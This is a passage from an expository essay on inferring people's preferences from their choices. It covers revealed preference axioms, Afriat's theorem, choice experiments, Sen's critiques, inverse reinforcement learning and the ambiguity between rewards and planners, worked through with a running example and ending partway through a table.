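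Before language models existed, Carenini and Poole raised a different worry about any system that saves people effort by guessing their preferences from a few answers. If people form their preferences by working through the questions, someone who skips the questions never forms them, and may neither understand nor accept advice based on the guess, even if a full interview would have produced the same result. For Nadia, the hard part of the matching question was deciding what an hour a day was worth to her. She would still have to decide that even if a model correctly inferred $200 a minute from other engineers like her.

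## Reading preferences from choices

Since people's answers vary with the wording of the question, many economists would rather study what people buy. A shopper has to pay for what she takes home, and her receipts record many choices at different prices. Using revealed preference theory, economists can work out from these records whether she chose as if she had one stable ranking of everything she could afford, and which parts of that ranking they can infer.

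### What Samuelson proposed

Early economists largely explained buying as the pursuit of pleasure, and assumed that a person prefers whatever would bring her more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so economists should use only rankings. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen argued for removing measurable utility from economics, but the rankings they kept were still in people's heads. If preference were defined by choice, as Samuelson proposed, a theory of the consumer would need only prices, incomes and quantities.

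Most economists never accepted this definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Samuelson may later have changed his mind. But they kept his method. If Nadia buys one basket of groceries when she could have afforded another, she presumably likes the first at least as much. An economist can use her spending and the shop's prices to work out which other baskets she could have afforded, and so make many comparisons from a single purchase.

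### The weak and generalised axioms

Basket *x* is directly revealed preferred to basket *y* if Nadia bought *x* when *y* cost the same or less. The cost condition is *p*·*x* ≥ *p*·*y*, where *p* is the list of prices at the time and *p*·*x* is the cost of *x* at those prices.

Samuelson's condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that two different baskets cannot each be directly revealed preferred to the other. If Nadia bought *x* when she could have afforded *y*, she should never buy *y* when she could have afforded *x*.

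The weak axiom compares baskets only two at a time, so it misses cycles among three or more. Suppose Nadia spends $2 a day on one bag of food. On Monday rice costs $2, beans $1 and pasta $3, and she buys rice. On Tuesday beans cost $2, pasta $1 and rice $3, and she buys beans. On Wednesday pasta costs $2, rice $1 and beans $3, and she buys pasta. She has chosen rice over beans, beans over pasta, and pasta over rice, but no pair of days breaks the weak axiom. When she bought the beans, for instance, she couldn't afford the rice.

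The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out circles of any length. Call *x* revealed preferred to *y* if a chain of direct comparisons leads from *x* to *y*. The axiom requires that whenever *x* is revealed preferred to *y*, *x* cost at least as much as *y* when the agent bought *y*. Nadia's choices on Monday and Tuesday make rice revealed preferred to pasta, but on Wednesday she paid $2 for pasta when rice cost $1, so she violates the axiom.

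Unlike the weak axiom, the generalised axiom allows ties. If rice and beans both cost $2 and Nadia buys rice one day and beans the next, she may find them equally good. Her purchases break the weak axiom but not the generalised one.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that Hal Varian later restated using the generalised axiom. According to the theorem, a finite record of purchases, with the prices at the time of each, satisfies the axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function gives each basket bought at least as high a utility as any other basket the buyer could have afforded at the time. "Increasing" means that more is better. "Concave" means that the average of two baskets has at least the average of their utilities, which fits a taste for variety.

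One direction of the theorem is easy to see. Suppose a buyer always picks the affordable basket with the highest utility, and more is always better. If *x* cost less than *y* when she bought *y*, she could have had *x* plus a little extra, so *y* must have the higher utility. A cycle of such comparisons would require a basket to have higher utility than itself, so her purchases can't violate the axiom. More surprisingly, the converse also holds, so any record with no such violations fits some utility function.

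Samuelson first offered revealed preference as a replacement for utility theory, but in 1950 he treated the equivalence of the two theories as a vindication. Wong, in *The Foundation of Paul Samuelson’s Revealed Preference Theory*, disputes both that Samuelson completed his programme and that his contributions are consistent with each other. The equivalence is still useful to a researcher with purchase records, because she can test for utility maximisation without knowing anything about the utility function.

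### A test with two purchases

Suppose Nadia buys rice and beans each week, and (1, 2) means one bag of rice and two bags of beans. One week rice costs $1 a bag and beans cost $2, and she buys (1, 2), which costs 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = $5. She could have bought (2, 1) for 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = $4. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys (2, 1) for $5 when she could have bought (1, 2) for $4. Each purchase implies that she prefers the basket she bought to the other, so the two purchases conflict. Her record violates both axioms, and no utility function on which more is better can explain it.

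A buyer who fails an exact test might still be close to consistent, since misreading one price tag can be enough to fail. Afriat therefore proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly a record of choices fails. It relaxes the definition of revealed preference by a factor *e* between 0 and 1, so that *x* counts as directly revealed preferred to *y* only if *e* × (*p*·*x*) ≥ *p*·*y*. The index is the largest *e* at which no violations remain.

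In Nadia's case, each $5 purchase competes with a $4 alternative. At *e* = 0.9, $5 shrinks to $4.50, which is still more than $4, so the conflict remains. At *e* = 0.8 it shrinks to exactly $4, and the two baskets tie, which the generalised axiom allows. Any higher value of *e* brings the conflict back, so her index is 0.8, and she may have wasted up to a fifth of her budget. In the first week she spent $5 on (1, 2), although $4 would have bought (2, 1), which she apparently preferred the following week.

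Suppose instead that in the second week she buys (1, 3), which costs 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = $5. She could have bought (1, 2) for $4, so (1, 3) is revealed preferred to (1, 2). In the first week, (1, 3) would have cost $7 and she spent only $5, so her choice of (1, 2) that week doesn't reveal that she prefers it to (1, 3). Her choices no longer conflict, and the index is 1.

By Afriat's theorem, some well-behaved utility function must fit these two purchases. With *r* bags of rice and *b* bags of beans, one such function is

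*u*(*r*, *b*) = the smaller of *r* + 2*b* and 2*r* + *b* + 1

In the first week Nadia could afford only baskets with *r* + 2*b* at most 5. None of these scores above 5, and the one she bought, (1, 2), scores exactly 5. In the second week she could afford only baskets with 2*r* + *b* at most 5. None of these scores above 6, and the one she bought, (1, 3), scores exactly 6. So each week she bought a basket with the highest score she could afford. The same construction works for a longer record, with one expression for each purchase.

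Even a perfectly consistent record of choices usually reveals only part of a ranking, because functions that rank some options differently can fit it equally well. The function above gives (2, 2) a score of 6, the same as (1, 3). If we replace *r* + 2*b* with 2*r* + 4*b* − 5, both purchases are still the best available, but (2, 2) now scores 7, more than (1, 3). Nadia could not afford (2, 2) in either week, so her purchases don't show which of the two she prefers.

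### Experiments on consistency

In real shopping records, inconsistency is hard to tell from a change of taste or a reason to buy that an economist can't see. An experiment can offer someone many budgets in one sitting. The largest well-known example is *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), which tested 1,182 adults from a Dutch internet panel designed to represent the country's Dutch-speaking population.

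Each person made 25 decisions, one per round. In each round, a graph showed a line of possible ways to divide points between a blue account and a red one. The slope of the line determined how many points in one account the person had to give up for each extra point in the other, and it varied from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and one of the two accounts with equal probability, and paid the person €0.25 for each point in that account. The two accounts therefore worked like rice and beans, except that spreading points between them also reduced risk.

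Participants' efficiency index averaged 0.881, so on average their budgets would have had to shrink by about 12% to remove all violations. Of the 1,182 participants, 269 had no violations. Varian had suggested 0.95 as the threshold for close enough to consistent, and 45% of participants scored above it, but Choi and colleagues note that no natural threshold exists.

Scores varied less between social groups than within them. After adjusting for other characteristics, Choi and colleagues found that people over 65 lost about 5 percentage points more of their budgets to inconsistency than those under 35. The gap was 3.3 points between the lowest and highest income groups and 2.6 points between the lowest and highest education groups. In an earlier laboratory experiment at Berkeley, 93 students and staff did the same task and had an average score of 0.954, even though they faced 50 budgets and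 so had more opportunities to contradict themselves.

In a sample of 517 households, the researchers compared each household's savings, property and debts with the score of whoever managed its finances. Households where that person scored one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth, after allowing for income, education, age, occupation and family structure. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 15% to 19%. Adding household income from earlier years hardly changed the estimate, which counts against the explanation that consistent people had simply earned more.

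The link is less secure than the headline figure suggests. The main analysis used the logarithm of wealth, which excluded households with negative wealth. When the researchers analysed wealth in euros instead, the association narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. It also missed that level with Varian's index of consistency, though not with an index that counts how many of a person's choices fit together. Nor does the correlation show that consistency causes wealth, since people who take care over a graph on a screen may also take care over their savings.

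A 2018 study by Hyuncheol Bryant Kim, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues provides better causal evidence about education. It examined a randomised programme in Malawi that gave girls at secondary school a year of financial support. Four years later, those who had been offered support scored higher on consistency than those in the comparison group. Because the offers were random, the difference is unlikely to reflect family background.

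A person can score highly and still choose badly. Someone in the Dutch experiment who always put every point in the blue account would score a perfect 1, because her choices would be consistent with caring only about blue. But the accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever blue points cost more than red ones, she could have had the same chance of a larger prize by choosing red. Twenty-nine participants did something close to this.

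To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added the mirror image of each person's decisions, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. If only the payoffs matter, the mirror image should be an equally good choice. Nadia's two conflicting purchases are mirror images of each other. She buys (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1), each time getting more of whichever is more expensive. With the mirror images included, the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

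Federico Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito (2023) analysed three large experiments and found that many people who chose consistently did not maximise expected utility. Afriat's theorem requires only a ranking of baskets, so someone can pass his test without weighing prizes by their probabilities. The lottery questions put to Nadia assumed that she did weigh them this way.

### When random choices pass

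A record can satisfy the generalised axiom even if the choices in it weren't based on preferences. Suppose Nadia chose at random from everything she could buy for exactly $5 in each of the two weeks, including fractions of a bag. The two budget lines cross at 5/3 bags of rice and 5/3 bags of beans. Her choices would conflict only if she bought less than 5/3 bags of rice in the first week, when rice was cheap, and less than 5/3 bags of beans in the second, when beans were cheap. She could buy at most 5 bags of the cheaper food, so each of these has a probability of one-third. Both happen with a probability of one-ninth, so her random choices would satisfy the axiom eight times out of nine.

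If two budget lines never cross, every pair of choices passes the consistency test. This is common because incomes often change more than relative prices do. If Nadia gets a pay rise while prices stay the same, she can still afford her old basket but could not have afforded her new one before, so her purchases can't conflict.

The power of a test is its ability to detect choices that don't come from a stable ranking. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed estimating it by simulating people who choose at random from the same budgets. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 of them, and every one violated the generalised axiom at least once. The simulated people's efficiency index averaged 0.659, compared with 0.881 for the real participants. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, but only about 5% of the simulated ones did. Chance therefore can't explain the participants' consistency.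 But Choi and colleagues point out that someone who finds the task too complicated may adopt a simple rule of thumb and follow it consistently, and that the ranking it implies may not be her own.

Surveys of household spending often have much less power. In 2011 Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford proposed taking the proportion of households that pass and subtracting the proportion of all possible spending patterns that would pass. A theory that every household satisfies then scores close to zero if almost any spending pattern would have passed. A report that shoppers are consistent is more informative alongside how often shoppers choosing at random would be consistent at the same prices.

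### What the buyer believes

Hausman's objection that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences applies to these tests too. Suppose Nadia always buys a branded painkiller because she thinks it is stronger than the generic version, which has the same ingredients. Her purchases may satisfy the generalised axiom. If she learns the truth and switches, her full record may violate it, although what she wants from a painkiller hasn't changed.

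Some reply that economists don't need to know why people buy things. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that standard economics does not deal with mental processes at all. Kate Vredenburgh defends a more moderate position, close to Thoma's. Don Ross argues that we should count revealed preferences as real if attributing them to people helps us explain and predict behaviour in ways we otherwise couldn't.

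This is a good reply for predicting next month's sales of painkillers, provided that people's beliefs don't change. It fails if a government wants to know what would happen if every packet stated that the ingredients were identical. That prediction requires knowing how far Nadia's choice depends on her false belief. Experiments like the Dutch one reduce the problem by telling everyone the odds, though participants may still misunderstand them.

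### Menus and manners

Amartya Sen (1993) raised a different objection in *Internal Consistency of Choice*. Suppose a dinner guest politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Adding a second apple has apparently reversed her choice between the first apple and nothing, which violates the weak axiom, yet she doesn't seem confused. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

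In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) try to reconcile this objection with revealed preference theory. They add a list of what a norm forbids, in which each entry pairs an option with a menu from which it may not be chosen. The dinner guest's list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple when it is the only one. Her choice then only has to be at least as good as the options the norm permits. Leaving the last apple therefore doesn't reveal how much she likes apples, and the violation disappears.

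The method works, but it supports Sen's main point. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list that leaves at least one permitted option on each menu, so an economist could explain any choices by claiming that a norm forbade everything the person didn't choose. To prevent this, the economist needs independent evidence of the norm, perhaps the guest's own explanation of why she left the apple.

Sometimes a menu also provides information. In another of Sen's examples, a woman would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if he offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura explain this by distinguishing what she chooses from what she cares about. She prefers tea in a respectable house to going home, and going home to tea in a house where people take cocaine. She thinks the house is probably respectable if he offers only tea, but knows it isn't if he also offers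 cocaine. Her ranking of outcomes is the same in both cases, but an observer can see that only by knowing what she learned from the offer.

### Choosing out of duty

Sen's earlier article, *Rational Fools* (1977), distinguished sympathy from commitment. Suppose Nadia gives up a Saturday to help her brother move house. If his relief makes her happy, she acts from sympathy, and helping may be good for her too. If she would be happier at home but goes because she promised, she acts from commitment. An observer who records only that she went can't tell which motive she had.

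Sen complained that economists expected one ranking to represent a person's interests and welfare, summarise what she thinks should be done, and describe what she actually does. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

Hausman's definition of preference avoids part of this problem because Nadia's total ranking already takes her promise into account. Her choice to help therefore reveals what she prefers, given her beliefs, but not what would make her better off.

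People can choose consistently without being selfish. In 2002 James Andreoni and John Miller had people divide tokens between themselves and a stranger, at varying rates of exchange. Many gave some away, and about nine in ten participants satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Their generosity was consistent enough for a utility function to represent, although the experiment couldn't show whether they gave from sympathy or duty.

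### Preferences that no choice reveals

All these tests need choices, but many preferences never lead to one. People have preferences about the past, about what happens after their death, and about what paradise would be like, as well as about the elections and lottery draws mentioned earlier. An economist can ask people what they would choose if they could, but is then relying on their answers again.

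According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an economist can treat such an answer either as one more piece of behaviour, like buying rice, or as a report by someone with privileged access to her own mind. Treating it as behaviour keeps to the spirit of Samuelson's proposal, but the economist then has to explain why Nadia said it. She may have wanted to please the interviewer or to sound public-spirited. Treating it as a report means accepting the mental states that Samuelson wanted to avoid.

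Important choices are often rare as well. Nadia has signed one contract in a year, and a single choice satisfies the generalised axiom whatever she picked. An economist could pool the choices of many engineers at different salaries, but people with different preferences can look inconsistent when treated as one person, even if each of them is consistent. The evidence for Nadia's own ranking of the hospital, the bank and the university consists of the contract she signed, what she says, and anything we can learn about what she believed when she signed it.

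## Inferring preferences from agents who make mistakes

Nadia's signature at the bank depended on what she preferred, what she believed about the hospital's email, and how she made up her mind on the day of the deadline. Someone who knew two of these could often work out the third, but the signature alone doesn't determine any of them. To infer the preferences of people who sometimes choose badly, a researcher needs a model of their mistakes.

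### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, both to model how people and animals learn and to give machines goals that are hard to write down. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that economists had been working on almost the same problem since the 1980s.

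The method describes a person's circumstances as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of where each action leads. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value is the expected total of β^*t* × *r* over all future steps *t*, where *r* is the reward at that step and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The researcher observes the policy and searches for rewards that would make it a good policy. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a team at Google used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16–24%.

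Ng and Russell looked for rewards under which the observed policy beat every alternative by a clear margin. Real behaviour is rarely so tidy, so most later methods assume noisy rationality, which means that people choose better actions more often but not always. The usual formula is

P(*a*) = e^α*Q*(*a*) / (the sum of e^α*Q* over all available actions)

Here *Q*(*a*) is the expected total reward from taking action *a* and continuing from there, and α is the person's precision. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and when α is large she takes the best action almost every time. (With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the precision written separately.) Under this formula, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues used a model of this kind to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in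 a held-out sample.

### Cake or fruit

Suppose Nadia eats in the bank's canteen on 100 days and takes cake on 80 of them and fruit on the other 20. Under the formula,

α × (*u*(cake) − *u*(fruit)) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

Her choices determine only this product. If her precision is 10, cake is better by 0.139, and if it is 0.1, cake is better by 13.9. Watching her for another thousand days would give a more accurate estimate of the product, but it would not separate the two factors.

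This does little harm if we only want her ranking, since the unit of utility is arbitrary. If the canteen added yoghurt, we could still learn whether she values it closer to cake or to fruit. It matters more if her precision changes. A fall from 80% to 60% after a busy month could mean that she likes cake less or that she is too tired to choose carefully.

A negative precision also fits Nadia's choices. If α is −1 and fruit is better by 1.39, the product is the same. Nadia would then prefer fruit but mistakenly take cake on 80% of days, the same rate as if she preferred cake and usually chose what she preferred. Researchers rule out this possibility by assuming that α is positive, but observing more lunches could not confirm that assumption.

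Economists derive the same formula without assuming mistakes. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists' models assume that the person always takes the best option but knows things the observer doesn't. For example, Nadia may have had a large breakfast on the 20 days she chose fruit. So the record is equally compatible with 20 mistakes and with none.

Assuming positive precision is reasonable for choices like what to have for lunch, but it fails when someone keeps making the same mistake. If a smoker wants to quit but smokes every day, we would infer under this model that they love smoking.

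### Temptation and false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) tried to infer an agent's preferences and systematic mistakes together. They allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. With *k* = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the agent takes $100 today instead. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her now. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

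A "naive" agent of this kind expects to stick to her plans, while a "sophisticated" one foresees that she won't. In one of the tasks, an agent on a small map sets out by the shortest route for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Her route is strange if she simply wants donuts, because another branch was closer to where she started. It makes sense if she is naive and slightly prefers the café, but is tempted when she passes the shop because donuts give pleasure at once and the café's benefits come later. Another agent reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop. She may have foreseen the temptation, or been heading for a noodle shop on the way without knowing that it was closed.

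The program calculates how likely the observed route is under many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rate, precision and type of agent, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each combination given the route. In a third task, the same agent ended up at a donut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model without time-inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and classed the café trip as noise.

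Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same behaviour:

- They told 120 people that the agent knew the map, and showed them earlier trips that suggested she liked the café. These people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.
- Another 71 people had no such background and wrote their own explanations. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the program's top three, and false beliefs and simple preferences came ahead of temptation.
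- Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought that the agent preferred the café.

The last figure is close to the program's 59%, but its margin of error was 7 points, so it is also compatible with an even split. The explanations are better evidence that the program interprets behaviour as people do. They can't show that it finds the right preferences, because the agents existed only as lines on a map and there was no fact about what they wanted beyond those lines.

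The program also treats utility without discounting as what the agent really prefers. Someone who thinks that pleasure now matters more than health later could say that the agent preferred donuts all along. We can't tell from the three trips which of these influences to correct as errors.

### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this problem affects every attempt to infer preferences from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all her rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with an observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

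Even if an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, so that collecting more data can't help, every reward function *R* is compatible with the person's policy π, because for any *R* there is a planner that turns it into π.

Suppose Nadia always takes cake in the canteen and fruit at home. A friend might say that she prefers fruit but can't resist cake when it is on display. Three much odder pairs produce the same behaviour:

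- The planner ignores rewards and always produces "cake in the canteen, fruit at home", and every reward is zero. On this account Nadia has no preferences.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever Nadia does and 0 for anything else. She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she gets.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. She does the thing she likes least every time.

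Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. A robot that accepted the wrong pair could serve Nadia very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by regret, the difference between the best total reward she could have had and what she gets. They use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret.

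To see where the half comes from, suppose the robot must serve Nadia either cake or fruit, and each might be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. If it always serves cake, its regret could be as high as 2, the maximum, because she may value cake at −1 and fruit at 1. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is at most 1, half the maximum, and no other policy guarantees less. This bound covers the worst case. A robot with good reason to think that Nadia likes cake could expect to do much better, but it could not get that reason from her behaviour alone.

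### Why simplicity doesn't help

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler hypotheses to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. A simplicity prior gives simpler hypotheses higher probability before any evidence comes in.

In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function gives Nadia's policy. A program that describes the pair therefore needs only a short extra instruction to describe the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair can be described by the policy plus a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for what the policy does and 0 for anything else, then choose the action with the highest reward". All three degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple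 as a compatible pair can be.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible pair from its opposite. In the friend's account, Nadia prefers fruit and gives in to temptation at work. If we reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it does anything else, the behaviour stays the same and the description grows by little more than two minus signs. But in this new account Nadia prefers cake, and she fails to get what she wants when she is at home.

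This result depends on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the true pair takes one symbol to write and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages in which the instructions above are short, and they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Designing a language to favour the true pair is not much help, because the designer has to know which pair that is. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude these three, but would probably allow other degenerate pairs that divide the complexity more evenly.

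The rest of the argument is informal. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pairs people would find reasonable are much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate pairs. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, which they can't define formally. Their evidence is that a full account of someone's biases would need a lot of detail, such as how strongly an arbitrary number affects her in each situation. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier judgements, and centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple rule for separating preferences from mistakes.

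This evidence is suggestive but weak. Many detailed biases might follow from a few simple facts about how brains work, and failing to find a simple rule doesn't show that none exists. But the main result doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the right pair were as simple as the degenerate ones, a simplicity prior would still leave it roughly tied with them and with its own opposite.

### How people read one another

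People attribute preferences and mistakes to each other all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share some assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake. Observed behaviour cannot settle these assumptions, which they call normative. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives an example: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and this is not a good thing. Assumptions like this are so obvious that programmers may build them in without noticing.

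This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem makes preferences unknowable. But agreement doesn't prove that the shared assumptions are right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets as though he has that pair, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. The two motives give her exactly opposite rewards but lead to the same action.

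If Alice were a computer program, we could find out which motive she has by reading the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. This works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. The same difficulty arises with a brain, where nothing has a label. The theorem rules out learning preferences from policies alone, but some of the missing information may still be inside the agent.

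Asking Alice what she wants would be easier, but she could give the same answer if she wanted to lose and was lying about it. We therefore have to assume that people usually report their wants truthfully. The experiments on arbitrary prices and choice blindness are reasons to make that assumption only in some cases.

People can also report meta-preferences, such as "my moral values matter more than my tastes", which suggest how to interpret the rest of their behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong compare this to machine learning from a large set of data in which a person has labelled a few examples. They think that a complete list of such assumptions would be too long to write by hand. (Armstrong has also proposed a way to synthesise a utility function from them.)

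### Comparing the assumptions

Noisy rationality requires only one extra parameter and works well when mistakes are small and unsystematic. Modelling particular biases, as Evans and colleagues did, also handles mistakes that people repeat, but the researcher has to choose the biases in advance. Both approaches also require assumptions about what the person expects to happen and how she discounts the future.

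Those assumptions matter because rewards over time are ambiguous even for someone who plans perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, in general, behaviour alone identifies a reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". Suppose Nadia's discount factor is 0.9 per step. She may have no feelings about trains, or she may get a reward of 900 for boarding one and −1,000 for getting off at the next step. Since 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, the reward and the penalty cancel out, and she makes the same journeys either way. But if her discount factor were 0.91, the penalty would be worth −910 when she boards, and every train journey would be worse by 10, which could easily outweigh the difference between two routes.

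Researchers can remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people who read stories in instalments. Readers can stop at any time, and the researchers assumed that stopping is worth exactly zero. This let them separate how much readers enjoy the current episode from how much they look forward to later ones. The assumption is plausible for fiction, but when such an assumption is wrong, a model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do when conditions change.

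Haoyang Cao and colleagues also proved in 2021 that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes the person makes decisions in a particular way, so it doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which applies even when we know what the person would do in every situation.

Researchers can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. In a 2025 study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust discuss, Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers want to win the game. They then inferred the servers' beliefs about each type of serve from their choices, and argued that distorted beliefs explain the poor ones. This works because few people doubt what a tennis player wants during a match, but researchers couldn't safely make a similar assumption about what Nadia wants from a job.

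*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when such assumptions are slightly wrong, for perfect rationality and two versions of noisy rationality. The noisy models tolerate some kinds of error about how people choose, while perfect rationality tolerates none. But for all three, an arbitrarily small error about the discount factor, or about where actions lead, can produce a reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. A small mistake in modeling how Nadia makes decisions may therefore lead to a badly wrong conclusion about what she wants. These are worst cases, though, and large rewards that cancel out, like those for boarding and leaving the train, may be rare in practice.

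A more recent approach limits how bad people's mistakes can be without specifying how they make them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) starts with several imperfect people and a declared limit on how far each falls short of the best possible result. It keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit.

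In the canteen, suppose the values of cake and fruit are positive or zero and add up to 1. Nadia takes cake 80% of the time, and we assume that she loses at most 0.2 on average through her choices. If fruit were better by *g*, she would lose 0.8 × *g*, so *g* can be at most 0.25. This rules out that Nadia hates cake, but she may still mildly prefer fruit. Now add a colleague with the same tastes who takes cake 95% of the time and loses at most 0.05. Fruit can then be better by only about 0.05. However, no amount of this kind of data can rule out that cake and fruit are equally good, because then nobody is making a mistake. Kim and colleagues recognise this problem and add further conditions to avoid choosing such uninformative rewards.

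They also prove that the behavior of sufficiently varied people can reveal approximately which reward functions make the best policy optimal, even if none of those people comes close to following it. But the result requires some of the declared limits to be nearly exact, and setting such a limit requires knowing how far people fall short of getting what they want before knowing what they want. The method also assumes that everyone has the same reward function, which may be true of drivers trying to avoid accidents but is unlikely for engineers choosing jobs.

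Learning people's mistakes along with their preferences also makes the mistakes easier to exploit. Gorman and Armstrong simulated systems that recommend videos to 150 users, whose decisions depended on both their preferences and their weakness for tricks such as cliffhangers. A system that knew both and tried to get users to finish videos succeeded 77% of the time, but left them an average of 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose the videos users would most enjoy got them to finish only 46% of the time, but left them about 3 points better off. Gorman and Armstrong chose the rewards and probabilities themselves, so the simulation doesn't measure how much harm real systems do. They conclude that it is safer for an AI system to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases first and then infer their values from their behavior.

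## Correcting preferences for ignorance and error

We can't distinguish people's mistakes from their preferences by behaviour alone, so anyone who wants to correct a preference must first decide what counts as a mistake. The easiest case is a wish based on a false belief about how to get something else the person wants.

The philosopher Peter Railton described such a case in 1986. Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable, and craves a glass of milk, which he hopes will settle his stomach. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better. Since Lonnie wants to feel better, a friend can set aside his wish for milk without questioning any of his aims. The friend can check whether that wish depends on a mistake by telling him the facts. If Lonnie then asks for water, it did. If he still wants milk because it reminds him of home, he has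 to choose between comfort and health, and more medical facts may not settle that choice.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give a similar example. Some energy companies sell the same product at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely call this a mistake because nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same electricity. But there is no such agreement on how to rank cake and fruit, or Nadia's jobs.

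### Choices that never conflict

In papers from 2007 and 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that requires no knowledge of a person's aims. Under this criterion, one option is better for her than another if she never chooses the second when both are available, however they are presented. Presentation includes features that may affect her choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to her welfare, such as the layout of a counter.

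Suppose the bank's canteen offers two foods each day, one at the front of the counter and one at the back, and Nadia chooses as follows:

| On the counter | Her choice with the first food in front | Her choice with the second food in front |
|---|---|---|
| Cake and fruit | Cake | Fruit |
| Cake and a stale sandwich | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit and a stale sandwich | Fruit | Fruit |

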